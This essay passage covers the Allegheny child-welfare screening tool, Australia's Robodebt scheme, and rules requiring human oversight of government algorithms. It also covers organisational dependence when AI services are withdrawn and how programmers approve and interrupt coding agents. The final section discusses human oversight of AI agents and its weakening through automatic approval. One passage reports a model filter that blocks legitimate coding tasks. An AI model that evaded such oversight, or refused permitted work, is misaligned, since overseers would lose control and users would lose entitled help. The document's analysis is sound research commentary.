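The doctors in the colonoscopy studies made every decision themselves and used AI only for part of the search. Some public agencies have delegated more. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a statistical model scored reports of child abuse and neglect before a worker decided which ones the county should investigate. In Australia, a program inferred from tax records that people on welfare owed money and sent them demands for repayment, with as little work by officials as possible. The Allegheny tool has produced some of the better evidence that people can oversee a system in practice. The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, ended in a public inquiry and about A$2.4 billion in redress.

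Both systems are simple by current standards, and the Australian one did not learn from data. They are still useful cases of delegation because an organisation can leave many decisions to even a crude program.

### How a phone call becomes a score

When someone calls the Allegheny County hotline about a child, a call worker either "screens in" the report, which sends a social worker to visit the family, or screens it out. The worker knows what the caller said and can look up county records on the children and adults involved, including earlier welfare cases and criminal history. These records run to hundreds of items, so they are hard to use systematically for every call. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to condense them into one number.

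*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the tool scores each call. For each child, one statistical model estimates the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home, and another estimates the chance that somebody will call the hotline about the child again. Both models were built from the county's referrals between 2010 and 2014. The tool converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20, where each step covers a twentieth of cases. The worker sees only the highest score that either model gives to any child in the call. If two siblings score 6 and 12 for removal, and 15 and 8 for another call, the worker sees a 15.

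The worker may decide against the score, but needs a supervisor's approval to screen out a call that the tool labels a "mandatory screen-in". The tool applies this label if any child scores 18 or more for removal. Workers still screened out about a third of the calls with this label.

### What workers did with wrong scores

Automation bias could lead a call worker to screen out a child in danger because the score is low (an error of omission), or to send an investigator to a family because the score is high, even though everything else she knows suggests she shouldn't (an error of commission). The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes.

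A software fault in Allegheny's screening tool let researchers study how workers handled errors without planting any. Some of the tool's database queries returned zeros instead of real values, so it calculated some scores from incomplete histories. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most were the same or close. The researchers left out calls the county must investigate by law and calls about families with an open investigation, because workers had no choice in those. That left 11,802 calls.

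Workers did pay attention to the tool. They chose different cases after the county introduced it, although the share of calls they screened in stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it has staff for. Of the calls that the recalculated scores put in the mandatory group, workers screened in 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards.

But workers also used their own judgment. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and only around 30% of the others. They screened in calls that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The findings of the social workers who then visited the families mostly supported these decisions. In the same score range, the social workers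 opened a case for more than half of the investigated calls whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

Workers coped less well with scores that were too high. They screened in 57% of the calls that the tool displayed as mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all the calls it displayed as mandatory. Some of the wrongly labelled families may have needed an investigation for other reasons. Workers may also have accepted more of these labels because they needed a supervisor's permission to reject one, whereas they could correct a low score on their own.

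None of this shows that anyone noticed the fault. A worker who reads the records and listens to the caller forms her own view of the risk, which will tend to agree more with the correct score than with a faulty one, even if she never suspects the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the problem if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, which suggests that the workers had not detected it. Whether they noticed hardly matters for the child in question, but it matters for oversight of the system, because workers can get many individual cases right while the tool goes on producing wrong scores and nobody stops it.

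The study can't isolate what made workers so resistant to wrong scores, because the researchers examined past records and could not vary the conditions. They suggest that it helped to have access to the original records, which were still correct when the tool's copy was not, and time to read them. The workers had also learned to screen calls before there was a score, an advantage that may not last. The data end in December 2017, only 17 months after the tool's introduction, and the researchers leave open whether people who start the job with a score would do as well. Shen and Tamkin's experiment raised the same worry about programmers who learn with an assistant.

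### Racial disparities with and without the workers

A second Allegheny study, by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, compared the workers' decisions with those that the tool would have made alone. Shortly before it came out in 2022, county staff told the researchers that there were errors in the data and then sent a new set. The researchers repeated every calculation and published both versions, in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. With the new data, the shares of children whom each would have screened in are:

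| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The racial gap is more than twice as large when the tool decides alone as when workers decide with its help. The original data gave a similar result, 20 points versus 9. Researchers had not expected this from interviews and observation, because studies of child welfare had shown that workers make racially disparate decisions even without an algorithm.

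The study's title says that workers reduced disparities, but it would be more accurate to say that they prevented the tool from making disparities worse. They reduced disparities only in comparison with the tool. The first two rows of the table show that the gap barely changed when the county introduced the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues also found no significant change in either direction.

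The figure for the tool alone also depends on a hypothetical rule of investigating every child the tool labels high risk. The county would then have investigated 58% of all the children, more than the workers did. Under a stricter rule of investigating only the children labelled mandatory, it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points. The workers' gap is smaller than the tool's under either rule, but how much credit they deserve depends on which rule one thinks the county would have adopted.

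The corrected data reversed one finding. In the original version, the tool alone was more accurate than the workers (51.0% versus 46.5%), but in the corrected version it was slightly less accurate (48.4% versus 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better, and they doubt that the comparison means much. It judges workers on how well they predict the outcome the tool predicts, which is not what the workers are trying to do, and an investigation can itself affect what later happens to the child. The reversal also shows that administrative records can mislead outside researchers. Stapleton and colleagues had followed the method of an earlier evaluation that the county commissioned, and they still needed someone inside the agency to tell them that one column of the data was unreliable.

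### How Robodebt invented debts

Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, created Robodebt. A public inquiry into the scheme published its findings in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission described the software as a set of business rules that could do only what its programmers had specified. The harm came from a wrong rule and from the decision to apply it without checking.

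Under Australian law, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on what she earned in that fortnight, but the tax office's records show what an employer paid over a longer period, often a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the program divided the year's income by the number of fortnights, compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight, and treated any excess as unreported income.

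Take someone who earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other half and truthfully declares that she earned nothing. Her income for the year is 13 × A$1,000 = A$13,000. The program spreads it over 26 fortnights:

A$13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 per fortnight

It therefore counts A$500 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no job, or A$6,500 in total. If, to simplify, a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she would appear to have been overpaid A$200 in each of those fortnights and to owe A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

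The program also underestimates her income in the half-year when she worked, but that error doesn't cancel the other one, because she was not claiming benefits then. Averaging is correct for someone who earns the same amount all year but not for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. The program could average over a shorter period if the employer had supplied dates, but employers did not have to give any period more precise than the financial year.

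The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who later analysed the data for the royal commission, warned about the error in 2017. In the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time that the department could not possibly have done this.

### The checks that officials removed

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. According to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the royal commission's overview, staff each year picked about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, asked the recipient whether there was a simple explanation and, if there wasn't, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. The department might claim a debt only after these steps.

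Robodebt was supposed to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Compliance officers, at 20,000 a year, would have needed about 43 years. The government expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and those savings depended on processing most cases without officers. So the department stopped checking with employers and treated the tax figure as correct unless the recipient could show otherwise.

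Recipients had to explain earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people were reluctant to ask a former boss for proof of earnings because it would reveal that they had claimed welfare. The department left the compliance division's phone number off its letters so that people would respond online. It also sent letters to old addresses and to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked.

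In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected the program to average most people's incomes and bill them because they had not replied. Replying did not always help. The website asked people to confirm their employer's name and the amount they had earned, and many did because the yearly total was right. Their formal approval did not protect them from the error, because the program then averaged that total and claimed a debt, which nobody had told them it would do.

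### Five years of warnings

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, a separate department in charge of welfare policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the legislation. In February 2015, ministers were told in a briefing that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following month did not mention averaging. It stated that no legislation was necessary and, falsely, that the method of assessing income would remain the same. An honest proposal would have required parliament to change the terms on which people had already received benefits, and the royal commission was sure that this would have met opposition.

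Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, and the department paused the scheme in January 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government agencies, concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law. The department then restarted it.

In a separate investigation of six people, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Another had intentionally misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The Commission cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution because there was too little evidence admissible in a criminal court.

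This makes it harder to treat Robodebt as a purely structural failure in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, since an honest answer to the Ombudsman might well have ended the scheme in 2017. But the royal commission found many other failures, including government lawyers who left doubtful advice unresolved and an appeals tribunal whose decisions made no difference to the scheme as a whole. Ministers wanted savings, and officials went to great lengths to provide them. The delegation was also not gradual, since the government adopted it as one budget measure within a few months.

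Lawyers eventually ended the practice of raising debts solely by averaging. The law firm Gordon Legal started a class action in 2019, and that September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of the averaging process broke the law. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* dates the end of the practice to November 2019, about five years after the first legal warning. In 2020 the government settled the class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging.

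The scheme affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. The A$2.4 billion in redress includes A$1.76 billion in cancelled and refunded debts, A$112 million in earlier compensation, and a further A$475 million that the government agreed to pay in 2025, subject to court approval. The inquiry also linked the scheme to at least three suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

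### Discretion, time and the burden of proof

Unlike Robodebt officers, Allegheny's workers had discretion. They could reject a score, and often did. But discretion would have been of little use without the records, the caller's account and enough time to consider both. Even with authority to cancel any debt, a Robodebt officer who had hundreds of files to clear each day and could see only the averaged income would have had no way to know which debts were false.

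Local knowledge is a less obvious difference, because Robodebt had access to plenty of it. Recipients knew best when they had worked. Under the old procedure, an officer talked to them and used what they knew. Robodebt accepted that knowledge only as documents uploaded to a website, and many recipients did not have the documents.

The burden of proof probably mattered most, because it determined what happened when nobody did anything. In Allegheny, a score led to no investigation until a trained worker with access to the file made a decision, so an error had to get past that worker first. In Australia, if the recipient did nothing, the program claimed a debt, and the government could deduct it from later benefits or a tax refund. An error therefore stood unless the recipient, who was often in financial difficulty, got it overturned.

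This explanation comes from two cases that differ in many other ways. Allegheny's tool was meant to direct a fixed number of investigations towards the right children, and Robodebt was meant to save money, so officials had different reasons to listen to complaints. The errors also differed, since Allegheny's fault affected some scores, usually by little, whereas Robodebt's averaging was unsound as a method. If Allegheny had paid for its tool by dismissing most of its call workers, its record might look much worse.

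### Rules that require a human

One could conclude from both cases that a human should always make the final decision, and many governments have adopted some version of this rule. Green (2021) thinks such rules can do more harm than good. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty prohibit or restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

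His first objection is that people are bad at the task. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges do depart from the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, but often in order to detain people whom the tool would release, and more often to the disadvantage of Black defendants. Training reduces automation bias without removing it. There is also something contradictory about the job, since agencies adopt an algorithm because they expect it to predict better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. (Software developers who approve the work of coding agents are in a similar position.)

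His second objection, a political one, is that people may accept a system they would otherwise reject if they believe a human will catch its errors. Green's clearest example is a case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. That reassurance holds only if the score makes no difference, in which case there is no reason to use it. An oversight rule also gives officials and companies someone else to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

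Allegheny fits poorly with Green's first objection, and he acknowledges that workers there overrode many errors. However, he cites evidence from other fields that faulty algorithms made experts' judgements worse. The county also illustrates his second objection, because its officials defended the tool by pointing to the workers' willingness to use their discretion. Evidence supported that defence, but the county would presumably have offered it without evidence too, and outsiders could not have known whether it was supported until De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed the records.

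Some laws permit automated decisions as long as people can ask for a human to review them afterwards. Green objects that this relies on people who have already been harmed to request the review, when they may not know how to complain. Robodebt supports this objection, since recipients could dispute their debts and hundreds of thousands of people still ended up with false ones.

But Robodebt is also a problem for Green's proposed remedy, institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight will work, and then obtain public approval. Robodebt did go through a form of institutional oversight, since lawyers assessed it, Cabinet approved it and the Ombudsman investigated it. But the written justification and some of the answers to the Ombudsman were misleading. Green could fairly reply that all this happened in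 private, and that the public would have had a chance to object if the department had published the averaging rule. The Robodebt Royal Commission similarly recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms, and that the government consider setting up a body to audit automated decisions. It also recommended a legal duty on departments to assist the Ombudsman, and better ways for frontline staff to report problems.

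Some legal scholars doubt that the reforms will be enough. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that they protect individual rights better but do little about the structural reasons governments build such systems.

*Better Together?* (2025) reports a more recent field experiment that bears on Green's first objection. The experiment compared child-protection screening decisions made with and without access to a risk tool. Among children with low risk scores, access to the tool reduced racial disparities in who was investigated, possibly because a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. This result and the Allegheny finding that workers moderated the tool's disparities both count against the view that combining people and algorithms generally makes decisions worse. The experiment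 leaves open whether other agencies, with different families and differently trained workers, would see the same effect.

The experiment does not test Green's second objection, which is about what governments are willing to adopt. His evidence for that objection is policies, court judgments and public statements, which show how people justify these systems but not whether they would have rejected them without the promise of a human reviewer. Researchers could ask officials to assess the same flawed tool, telling only half of them that a caseworker will make the final decision. They could also record how many proposed systems agencies reject, and how carefully they test the others, before and after an oversight rule takes effect.

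## Dependence: what happens when an AI service is withdrawn

Australia could still pay welfare benefits after it stopped averaging incomes to calculate debts in 2019, because the payments did not depend on the debt program. Stopping is a harder choice for an organisation that uses AI for work it must keep doing.

While an AI system is running, it is difficult to tell how much harder the work would be without it. Staff get their work done, and the results look the same whether or not they could manage alone. Managers have little reason to find out, since switching off a working tool would reduce output and solve no problem they know about. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Star, a scholar of infrastructure, that people often see the true scale of a technology only when it breaks down.

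Withdrawing an AI service can reveal three degrees of dependence. The mildest is inconvenience, where people do the same work equally well but with more effort. The next is lower output, where they finish less or do it badly. The most serious is inability to perform a function, such as when a benefits office can no longer decide claims, or decides so few that applicants go without money.

The degree of dependence can change with time. An office that makes no decisions the morning after an outage may be working normally a week later. What replaces the system also matters. An office that swaps one company's chatbot for another's doesn't depend on the first company, but may still be unable to work without AI. The gradual disempowerment argument is mainly about this wider dependence, since people regain little control by moving from one AI system to another.

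### Italy without ChatGPT

From the start of April 2023 until late that month, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, over privacy concerns. ChatGPT was only about four months old, so the episode is a baseline from when people used AI lightly.

The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky studied the block through GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub time-stamps every public action, so researchers can see what a developer did each day. To allow for anything else that changed that week, such as the approach of Easter, the economists took the change in Italy and subtracted the change over the same days in countries without a block, a method called difference-in-differences.

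In their first version, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. They counted releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. The numbers in this example are simplified, but they match the size of the estimates for developers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Suppose that 2.4% of the Italians published a release on a given day before the block and 1.4% after it, while the share elsewhere rose from 2.0% to 2.2%:

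(1.4 − 2.4) − (2.2 − 2.0) = −1.2 percentage points

That is half of the Italians' starting rate of 2.4%. The calculation assumes that the Italian share would also have risen by 0.2 points without the block.

The drop lasted two working days, and the economists found no significant difference over the next three. Developers who listed no organisation showed no significant drop. Broader counts of activity didn't change significantly either, so the 50% figure depends on one rare event.

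Many Italians also tried to get around the block. On the first working day, Google's index of searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by about 52 points on a scale of 100. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-detect entry points to a network that hides people's location, rose by roughly a tenth over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that developers lost output because they were busy getting around the block. If so, the two-day drop reflects the time developers spent regaining access to ChatGPT and is weak evidence of how they would work without it.

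A year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that version. It analyzed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and no longer used releases as the main measure. The overall drop in output no longer appeared in the results. Italians were about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or request) on a given day, but their output did not otherwise differ significantly.

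Less experienced developers did better. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they couldn't recognise, but acknowledge that it may just have been a distraction. Both explanations are plausible for a chatbot of early 2023, but they aren't a reliable guide to what beginners would lose today.

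In the first version, the fall in releases had come mainly from developers with older accounts. The 2024 analysis found no significant change in that group's overall output. It covers only four working days before and four after the block began, so it can't show what happened over the rest of the month. Kreitmeir and Raschky also separate beginners from experts by the age of their GitHub accounts, which is a crude measure of experience. *Beyond Code* (2025), which studies the same block using France and Portugal for comparison, also warns that developers may differ between countries, which could bias this kind of estimate.

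Kreitmeir and Raschky also could not tell who had been using ChatGPT. Their averages mix people who had lost a daily tool with people who had never used it, so a small average change could hide a large one among heavy users. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a similar weakness in natural experiments, which are realistic but often lack data on how workers perform particular tasks. The block also removed only ChatGPT, so Italians could still use rival chatbots and GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code. The evidence from Italy therefore shows the second degree of dependence at most, and only on some measures of output.

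### Heavy users and short interruptions

Oh and colleagues recruited people in South Korea who used chatbots often and scored as dependent on them, and asked them to stop for four working days. Ten people completed the study, six of them students. They wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use a chatbot, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

Participants mostly described inconvenience or lower output. They found web searches laborious and had underestimated how long their tasks would take without AI. One stopped polishing emails to a professor. Some put tasks off until the four days were over, and others dropped them. They were reluctant to ask colleagues for help because they thought it would be a burden, though two who did ask found people more helpful than the chatbot. Participants also said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

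A few participants came close to saying they couldn't work without AI. A junior developer called himself someone "who can't even catch a bug". An undergraduate said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. As her remark suggests, when withdrawal is voluntary, the most dependent people can decline to take part or choose a week when it won't matter. Ten self-reports can't show how common her situation is.

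An outage removes that choice. Oh and colleagues mention one in November 2025, when a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, interrupted ChatGPT. The press reported on how much workers had come to rely on it. But reports of a short outage may contain little beyond complaints. Banerjee's *Is Claude's Fable 5 down?* describes a fault that stopped people from selecting Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's flagship model, for part of a Friday afternoon in 2026. At the peak, more than 400 users reported a problem to a website that tracks outages. We can't tell from that figure how many of them had work to do, or whether they did it some other way.

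A longer interruption to the same model is less informative than its length suggests. The US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 over export control concerns, and users got it back on 1 July, according to The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026). *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) puts the model's debut only three weeks before its return. Users had therefore had it for only a few days when they lost it, which is hardly long enough for them to forget other ways of working or for employers to dismiss staff who knew them.

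The model returned with a new filter that blocks sensitive requests and, as Anthropic had warned, sometimes blocks legitimate coding tasks. According to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*, a group called BridgeMind retested the model and reported that its debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 because the filter kept passing tasks to an older model. Nobody has independently verified these scores. But a supplier can withdraw part of a service while the product keeps its name, and an organisation that only records whether the service is available would miss the change.

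### The removal of Claude from US agencies

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies already using them six months to phase them out. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that several agencies began removing Claude immediately. They had not planned the change, so this is a clear case of forced replacement.

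Some civilian agencies replaced Claude quickly. A Treasury spokesman told FedScoop (*NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*) that about 100 engineers had moved to other companies' coding tools and that the move had "proceeded easily". The Office of Personnel Management said it had barely started using Claude and expected no effect on its functions. The State Department had built its internal chatbot to run on several models, so it could switch to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 within days. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* notes that GPT-4.1 was already outdated, so staff kept the chatbot but may have got worse answers. NASA had two chatbots that used Claude, and it was unclear whether either could switch to another model.

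The order also showed how little some agencies had recorded about their own use of Claude. FedScoop reviewed AI inventories from 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, despite the 100 engineers who used it. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude in its cybersecurity centre through a product from Andesite AI, which accessed the model through Amazon's cloud service. At the Department of Health and Human Services, officials switched off staff access and then told each division to work out which of its other systems depended on Claude.

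The Pentagon found it much harder to stop using Claude. Claude had been the first advanced model on its classified networks, and staff used it through Maven, a Palantir platform that organises intelligence and helps identify targets. The day after the order, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the US military kept using Claude in the war. In mid-March the department's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing Claude in those operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

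*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report published by Military Times, gives the most detail on what stopped working. An official said staff were now doing some searches of large datasets by hand, with tools such as Excel. Software developers had lost Claude's coding tool and stood to lose the agents they had built to sift data. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven. The head of one government contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months.

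The replacement took less time than that, but longer than the six months allowed. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the work on Maven had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that relying on one model had been a mistake. On 5 October, a little over seven months after the order, the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Several people told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. In the BBC's report, reprinted by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, sources describe Claude as embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile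 with Michael's statement that the Maven work had moved months earlier.

Seven months is a poor measure of how dependent the Pentagon was, because some staff stalled on purpose. They liked Claude and expected the dispute to end. They had some reason to, since a federal appeals court did not uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk until 25 September (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). A department that wanted to move quickly might have done so. The witnesses also had their own interests, since Michael was defending the policy and many of the staff and contractors who complained about it preferred Claude.

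The manual searches are good evidence that output fell, at least for a time. None of these reports describes a military function that stopped altogether, though the department would probably keep such a failure secret. The department kept using Claude while it installed other models, so it learned little about how it would cope without any of them.

### Measuring whether an institution can cope

None of this research measures whether an institution can function without AI. The Italian analyses count what individual developers did on GitHub, and the diary study records how ten individuals felt and worked. The reports on US agencies do cover institutions, but they rely on officials' statements and anonymous sources and give no figures for work done before and after the withdrawal.

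A study of an institution would have to start by choosing a function, such as deciding benefit claims, and setting a minimum level of service. Researchers would then count how many staff can still do the work without AI. They would need to test this by having staff decide a sample of past cases and checking the answers, because asking staff isn't enough. Like the colonoscopy studies, this test measures individuals. To maintain the service, an office also needs enough capable staff in the right places, with access to the files and the authority to decide.

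Many organisations have a written fallback procedure, but it can go out of date without anyone noticing. Researchers should record when staff last rehearsed the procedure, how much work they completed and what went wrong. They should also identify the suppliers the backup depends on. If the Department of Veterans Affairs had chosen a second security product that also ran on Claude, it would still have had no fallback.

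Time to recovery needs a careful definition, because an office can regain its AI service long before it clears its backlog. Suppose that 100 claims arrive each working day and that staff can decide up to 110 with AI but only 60 by hand. If the AI fails for ten working days, the backlog grows by 40 a day and reaches 400. Once the AI is back, staff can decide ten more claims a day than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes another 40 working days. A two-week outage would therefore cause delays for ten weeks. If the AI never came back, the backlog would keep growing until the office hired more people. The office would have lost the ability to perform its function, even though its staff were still deciding claims.

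Researchers could learn some of this from the next forced replacement if they started recording before the deadline. The Pentagon ordered its contractors to assess and report how far they relied on Anthropic, and those reports would be a useful starting point if the department released them. But to measure dependence on AI in general, an organisation would have to switch off every model for a while, perhaps in a few randomly chosen offices, and compare those offices with the rest.

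Announcing such a drill would make the results look better than they should, because staff could finish urgent cases beforehand and postpone others, as some of Oh and colleagues' participants did. An unannounced drill would be a better test, but the managers of a hospital or a benefits office would have good reason to refuse one. Researchers may have to start with work that can safely wait, but dependence does the least harm there.

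## Human oversight: approving and reviewing the work of coding agents

An organisation that keeps its AI running needs people who can tell when it is wrong and stop it. Allegheny's call workers, who had the records and could compare the score with the caller's account, did this fairly well for individual families. Programmers who use coding agents have a harder job. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task described in words, reads the project's files, writes code and runs commands until it finishes or needs help. It can easily take more actions in an hour than its user is willing to read.

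Programmers' tools log when somebody approves an action, interrupts an agent or comments on its code, so software development offers more data on oversight than almost any other field. But the logs rarely show which actions somebody should have stopped.

### Permission prompts and pull requests

People can check an agent's work before it acts and again when the code is finished. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default to approve each action. If it was about to delete a folder, it displayed the command and waited. The user could approve the command, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind. They could also approve everything in advance and interrupt if they saw something they didn't like. These checks protect the user's computer and whatever it is connected to, since a bad command can erase files or publish a password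 before anyone reads the finished code.

People and coding agents usually submit a finished change as a pull request, which is a request to merge it into the shared code. A reviewer reads the changed lines, works out their purpose, checks the test results, and then approves the request, asks for changes or just comments. If a merged change causes problems, the team can revert it, which restores the earlier code.

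Correct code can still be hard to review. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*. Respondents generally did not reject pull requests just because AI had written them, but they wanted a limited change, a reason for it, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Without these, reviewers have to work out the reason for the change and test it themselves, and agents have reduced the work of checking code much less than the work of writing it.

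Programmers can check a coding agent's work by approving its actions as it runs and by reviewing its code afterwards. A programmer who lets an agent run freely on a disposable copy of the project and then reads every line of the pull request gives up very little oversight. Most studies observe only one of these checks, so they can't show whether people who skip it make up for it at the other.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

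Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all of the agent's actions in advance in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work from a user's instruction until the agent stops.

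One could read this as a loss of oversight, in which people check each action at first and stop when nothing goes wrong. The longest 0.1% of turns also grew, from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026, and nobody knows how many users watch the screen for that long. The median turn stayed around 45 seconds.

Anthropic favors the interpretation that experienced users target their oversight better. Beginners who approve every step have little need to interrupt the agent, because they can refuse the next step. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. On this view, oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and approving dozens of harmless commands adds nothing.

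The reasons for the interruptions partly support this view. In 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, which suggests that they were paying attention. But users made another 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to carry on alone. Users therefore often interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

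The comparison also mixes the effect of experience with differences between heavy and light users. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Following the same people from their first session would separate the two explanations.

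Data from Anthropic's API, through which other companies build Claude into their own software, are less reassuring. People appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where mistakes are probably hardest to spot. Involvement may fall because approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them, and because complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

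Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Experts delegated more than novices, with each instruction leading to about 12 actions rather than five, and their sessions succeeded more often. This fits the idea that people who know their subject can safely delegate more. However, Claude judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so the link between them may be partly circular. If good supervision depends on expertise, people need to keep acquiring that expertise, and Shen and Tamkin's trial with 52 engineers gives some reason to doubt that they will.

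### A planted dangerous command

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but a plan gives people more to disagree with than a command to list files.

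The 3% of prompts that people refuse do matter for the autonomy study. Suppose that a turn brings three prompts. A user who refuses 3% of them will refuse at least one in about 9% of turns:

1 − 0.97³ ≈ 0.09

A user who switches to automatic approval loses all the refusals she would have made when prompted. The difference in interruptions between new and experienced users was only four percentage points. The number of prompts in this example is invented, and many refusals are probably trivial. But a rise in interruptions doesn't show that total human intervention has gone up, or even stayed the same.

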